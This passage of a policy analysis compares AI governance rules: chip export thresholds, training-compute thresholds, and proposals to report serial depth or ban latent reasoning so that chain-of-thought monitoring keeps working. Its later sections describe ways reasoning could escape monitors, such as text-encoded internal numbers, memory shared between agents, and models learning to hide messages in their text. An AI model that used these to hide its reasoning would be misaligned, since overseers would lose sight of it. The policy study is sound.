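| A800 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | October 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 | August 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 | October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | April 2025 |

The slower links made a difference, but developers could work around them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, and its engineers wrote in 2025 that they avoided splitting individual layers across chips during training because the links were too slow. Sanderson and colleagues cite V3 as evidence that export controls can't completely stop a country from building models near the frontier. They also quote DeepSeek's chief executive, who said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, which suggests that the controls did slow it down.

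In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the condition on link bandwidth, so any chip that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence. To prevent buyers from combining many small chips instead, the Bureau added a criterion called performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Chips with lower scores needed at least a notification to the government if their performance density was high enough.

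Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall just below the lower thresholds. One of these was a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, and another was a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The H20 scored 2,368 on about 814 square millimetres, a density of 2.9, so its score was too low for the first threshold and its density too low for the second. The rule no longer limited the speed of links between chips, so the H20 could have the same 900 gigabytes a second as the H100. The rule didn't limit memory either, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. Memory speed is often the bottleneck when a model generates text.

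In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence, as did any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link bandwidth. A few months later it agreed to grant such licences. In January 2026 the Bureau began to consider licences for China case by case for chips with a score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, subject to other conditions. Nvidia's H200 has a higher score and more memory bandwidth than the H20, but is below both limits.

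For each of these products, Nvidia reduced whichever quantity the rule measured and kept the others high, which required no technical breakthrough. A manufacturer can easily evade a rule about one design feature this way when it can change that feature cheaply.

### Thresholds for training

Other rules are based on how many operations a developer uses to train a model, however long the training takes. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Its developer must notify the European Commission and then assess and reduce the model's systemic risks.

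American rules have used a threshold ten times as high, at 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than that, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models above the same threshold and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. The law places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶.

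A training run of 10²⁵ FLOPs takes about seven million hours on an H100 that runs at 40% of its top speed. At $2 an hour, that costs $14 million. A chip that does the same work at half the price halves the cost, so the threshold gradually applies to smaller companies. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading models grows fivefold a year, and at that rate they cross the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds in about 17 months. GPT-4 was among the first models to pass 10²⁵, in 2023, and Epoch AI had identified more than 30 above it by mid-2025.

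Better methods have the opposite effect. If a new design reaches the same ability with a tenth of the computation, a model that would have exceeded the threshold can stay below it. A threshold set at a fixed number of operations can therefore cover ordinary models that have become cheap to train while missing capable ones that use computation more efficiently.

The rules also define operations differently. The chip rule multiplies operations by their length in bits, so two 8-bit operations count as much as one 16-bit operation. The AI Act counts each floating-point operation once, whatever its length. Read literally, it doesn't count integer operations, while California counts both kinds equally. A developer who moved training to integer formats could therefore lower its count under the AI Act without doing less computation, though the Commission might not accept that reading.

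### The dispute over counting FLOPs

Sara Hooker criticised these thresholds in her 2024 paper *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, arguing that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Small models often outperform older large ones, and better data, tools and fine-tuning improve models while barely increasing the training count. She recommended thresholds that change as the field does, such as a percentile of the models released in a given year, combined with other measures of risk.

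Training thresholds don't count the computation a model uses at run time, which can improve its performance. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored higher on ARC-AGI-1 when it used more computation to answer. Training totals can also mislead when developers change how they train. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 took less training computation than GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model that was weaker at reasoning.

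In a 2024 paper, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended regulatory thresholds based on the amount of computation used to train a model. They accept that this amount is a crude proxy for risk, and argue that regulators should use it only to decide which models to examine more closely. It suits that purpose because developers can estimate it before training, calculating it takes almost no effort, and outsiders can check it roughly from the number of chips and how long they ran. Using less computation to avoid the rule also usually means building a weaker model.

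Much of the disagreement disappears if the threshold is only a first filter. Hooker's examples show that computation ranks models badly by risk, but a filter can still work if it catches most of the dangerous ones. Run-time computation is a more serious objection because it can make a model that fell below the threshold more dangerous later. But a small model that runs for longer still relies on the capabilities it gained in training, and nobody has shown that the extra running time generally closes the gap with the largest models.

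The AI Act partly follows the filter approach. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users. But the duties begin when a model is presumed to pose systemic risk, before anyone has tested it. California's definition has no such exceptions.

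Both laws provide for revision. The AI Act directs the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, such as when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. California requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 left the threshold at 10²⁵ and clarified what to count, including computation that generates synthetic training data, but didn't extend the count to ordinary use.

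### Reporting serial depth

Some researchers want developers to report design features directly. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks AI companies to report opaque serial depth, the measure that Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced, but sets no maximum. The reports are meant to show early whether a company is moving towards models that can do long reasoning outside readable text.

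Reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes that a company uses only internally. Redwood Research says prototypes should be included because public understanding needs to keep pace with research on new designs, and because a company loses less by abandoning a design early.

Companies regard their architectures as trade secrets, so the proposal doesn't require them to show the design to anyone. A third party could interview employees and offer them a way to report false statements. The company would publish its method of calculation, apply it to a model with public weights, and report its own model's depth as a multiple of the public model's. Using a ratio avoids the problem that different ways of counting steps give very different totals. OpenAI's statement that Astra's depth is within a factor of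 two of GPT-4's is also a comparison, but GPT-4's design is secret, so nobody outside OpenAI can work out the absolute figure.

Interviews are weaker evidence than an inspection. They would probably expose a large, deliberate lie, since many employees know how a company's main model works, but they are less likely to reveal an error in the calculation or a disagreement about what counts as readable text.

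Developers could also try to satisfy the definition without keeping the reasoning readable. Sheffield and colleagues describe a model that translates its internal numbers into long blocks of text after each pass and then translates them back. The depth looks low because every step goes through text, but the model is still doing latent reasoning if the text is long enough to reconstruct the numbers almost perfectly. Their definition excludes this design because training has turned the text into a code for another kind of data.

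To apply that exclusion, someone has to judge the training method as well as the architecture. Sheffield and colleagues consider a more mechanical rule that counts any point where the model outputs only a few bits as readable. This would require less judgement, but it would approve a model that reasons in invented symbols with no human meaning. It would also have to cover stored results, because one pass could save thousands of bits in a cache for later passes to read. Banning caches would rule out ordinary transformers.

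Measuring depth also misses some hidden communication. If one agent sends another its stored internal numbers, the two can exchange a lot of unreadable information with only a small increase in depth. Redwood Research therefore asks companies to disclose separately whether agents share such numbers or keep memories in that form. Measuring depth also misses what a shallow model can learn from the outputs of a deep one. Sheffield and colleagues worry that this could include skills such as hiding messages in its text, so they want companies to disclose this kind of training too.

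Faster chips don't change a model's depth, but the definition still includes a limit on the number of operations. Almost any function has a shallow circuit if the circuit can be enormous, so Sheffield and colleagues limit the circuit to 10²⁶ gates. They think this is about a million times more than current models need, and say the limit could be raised later, perhaps for a large group of agents. A design measure can therefore need updating as computation grows, though far less often than an export limit.

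### Agreements to avoid latent reasoning

A stricter option is to avoid designs that reason in internal numbers, which some researchers call neuralese. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to prefer readable designs and asks them to publish tests of how readable their models' reasoning is. Others have discussed a binding commitment.

Its chances depend on the cost, which IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* calls the monitorability tax. The paper suggests that the size of this tax determines whether voluntary agreements are enough or whether domestic law or international agreements are needed. A forum post, *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, guesses that latent reasoning will probably win if readable reasoning makes models more than about three times less efficient. It also warns that if an agreement later collapsed, companies could rush to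 apply all their accumulated computing power to the newly permitted designs.

Faster chips change how much a company gains by breaking a rule written in design features, but not which designs the rule covers. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of that gain for the largest models.

Another dispute is whether a commitment should name designs or set a standard for test results. A standard based on tests allows any architecture that people can still monitor, which matters if latent reasoning turns out to be easy to interpret. A contributor to *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* objects that tests alone will overestimate safety, and suggests combining the two kinds of commitment. This makes sense because a model might behave well in a test and reason less readably elsewhere, while a list of forbidden designs will miss new ones. For instance, a limit on the number of loops per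 token would not cover the shared memory described in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, focuses on results. It proposes that developers disclose four things: how natural a model's reasoning text is, how faithful it is, how often monitors detect bad behaviour, and how much the text helps them detect it. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them discloses all four.

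### What the EU asks about architecture

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to document design features, including the architecture and the number of parameters. Under the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to show compliance, signatories also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. The report describes the model's architecture at a high level and explains how the model differs from the signatory's other models.

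Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, says the code turns the monitorability reports that Korbak and colleagues asked for into a filing to the AI Office. The code is less specific than that suggests. It lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning among examples of emerging safety measures, but doesn't define a unit such as serial depth. A developer that switched to a looped transformer would presumably have to mention the change, but a high-level description could omit the number of loops and whether they share memory.

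### The rules compared

| Rule | Can outsiders check it? | Can the maker know in advance? | Can someone meet it in letter only? | Does it need revision when chips improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a computer | Yes, from its specifications | Yes | Yes, by linking smaller computers | Yes, often |
| Bandwidth between chips | Yes, by measurement | Yes | Yes, as with the A800 and H800 | Yes, as ordinary links get faster |
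| Chip score and density | Yes, by measurement | Yes | Partly, as with the H20 | Yes |
| Training operations | Roughly, from chips and time | Mostly, from the training plan | Yes, with more computation at run time | Yes, and when methods improve |
| Reported serial depth | Only with the company's help, unless the design is public | Yes | Partly, by sharing internal numbers between agents | Rarely |
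| Ban on latent reasoning | Only with the company's help, unless the design is public | Yes, for designs it names | Yes, with a design it doesn't name | No, but the incentive to break it may grow |
| EU description of architecture | The AI Office can ask for more | Yes | Yes, with a vague description | No |

The design rules for models do best on the last question. They do worst on the first, because a company can keep a model's architecture secret while millions of people use it, whereas anyone can buy a chip and measure it.

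The chip rules also show that a rule written in design features doesn't necessarily last longer than one written in operations. The Bureau dropped the 600-gigabyte condition after a year, while the EU kept its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs through two years of rapid growth. The rules fared differently because Nvidia could slow a link and keep most of a chip's value, whereas a developer who cuts training computation usually gives up some of the model's ability.

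Redwood Research's trigger for reporting is the best public model of six months earlier, not a fixed number. It rises automatically as models improve, much like Hooker's percentile. But it requires an agreed way to compare models, and such comparisons can change with the harness, the software around a model. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended so much on the harness that the same model could score above or below a threshold.
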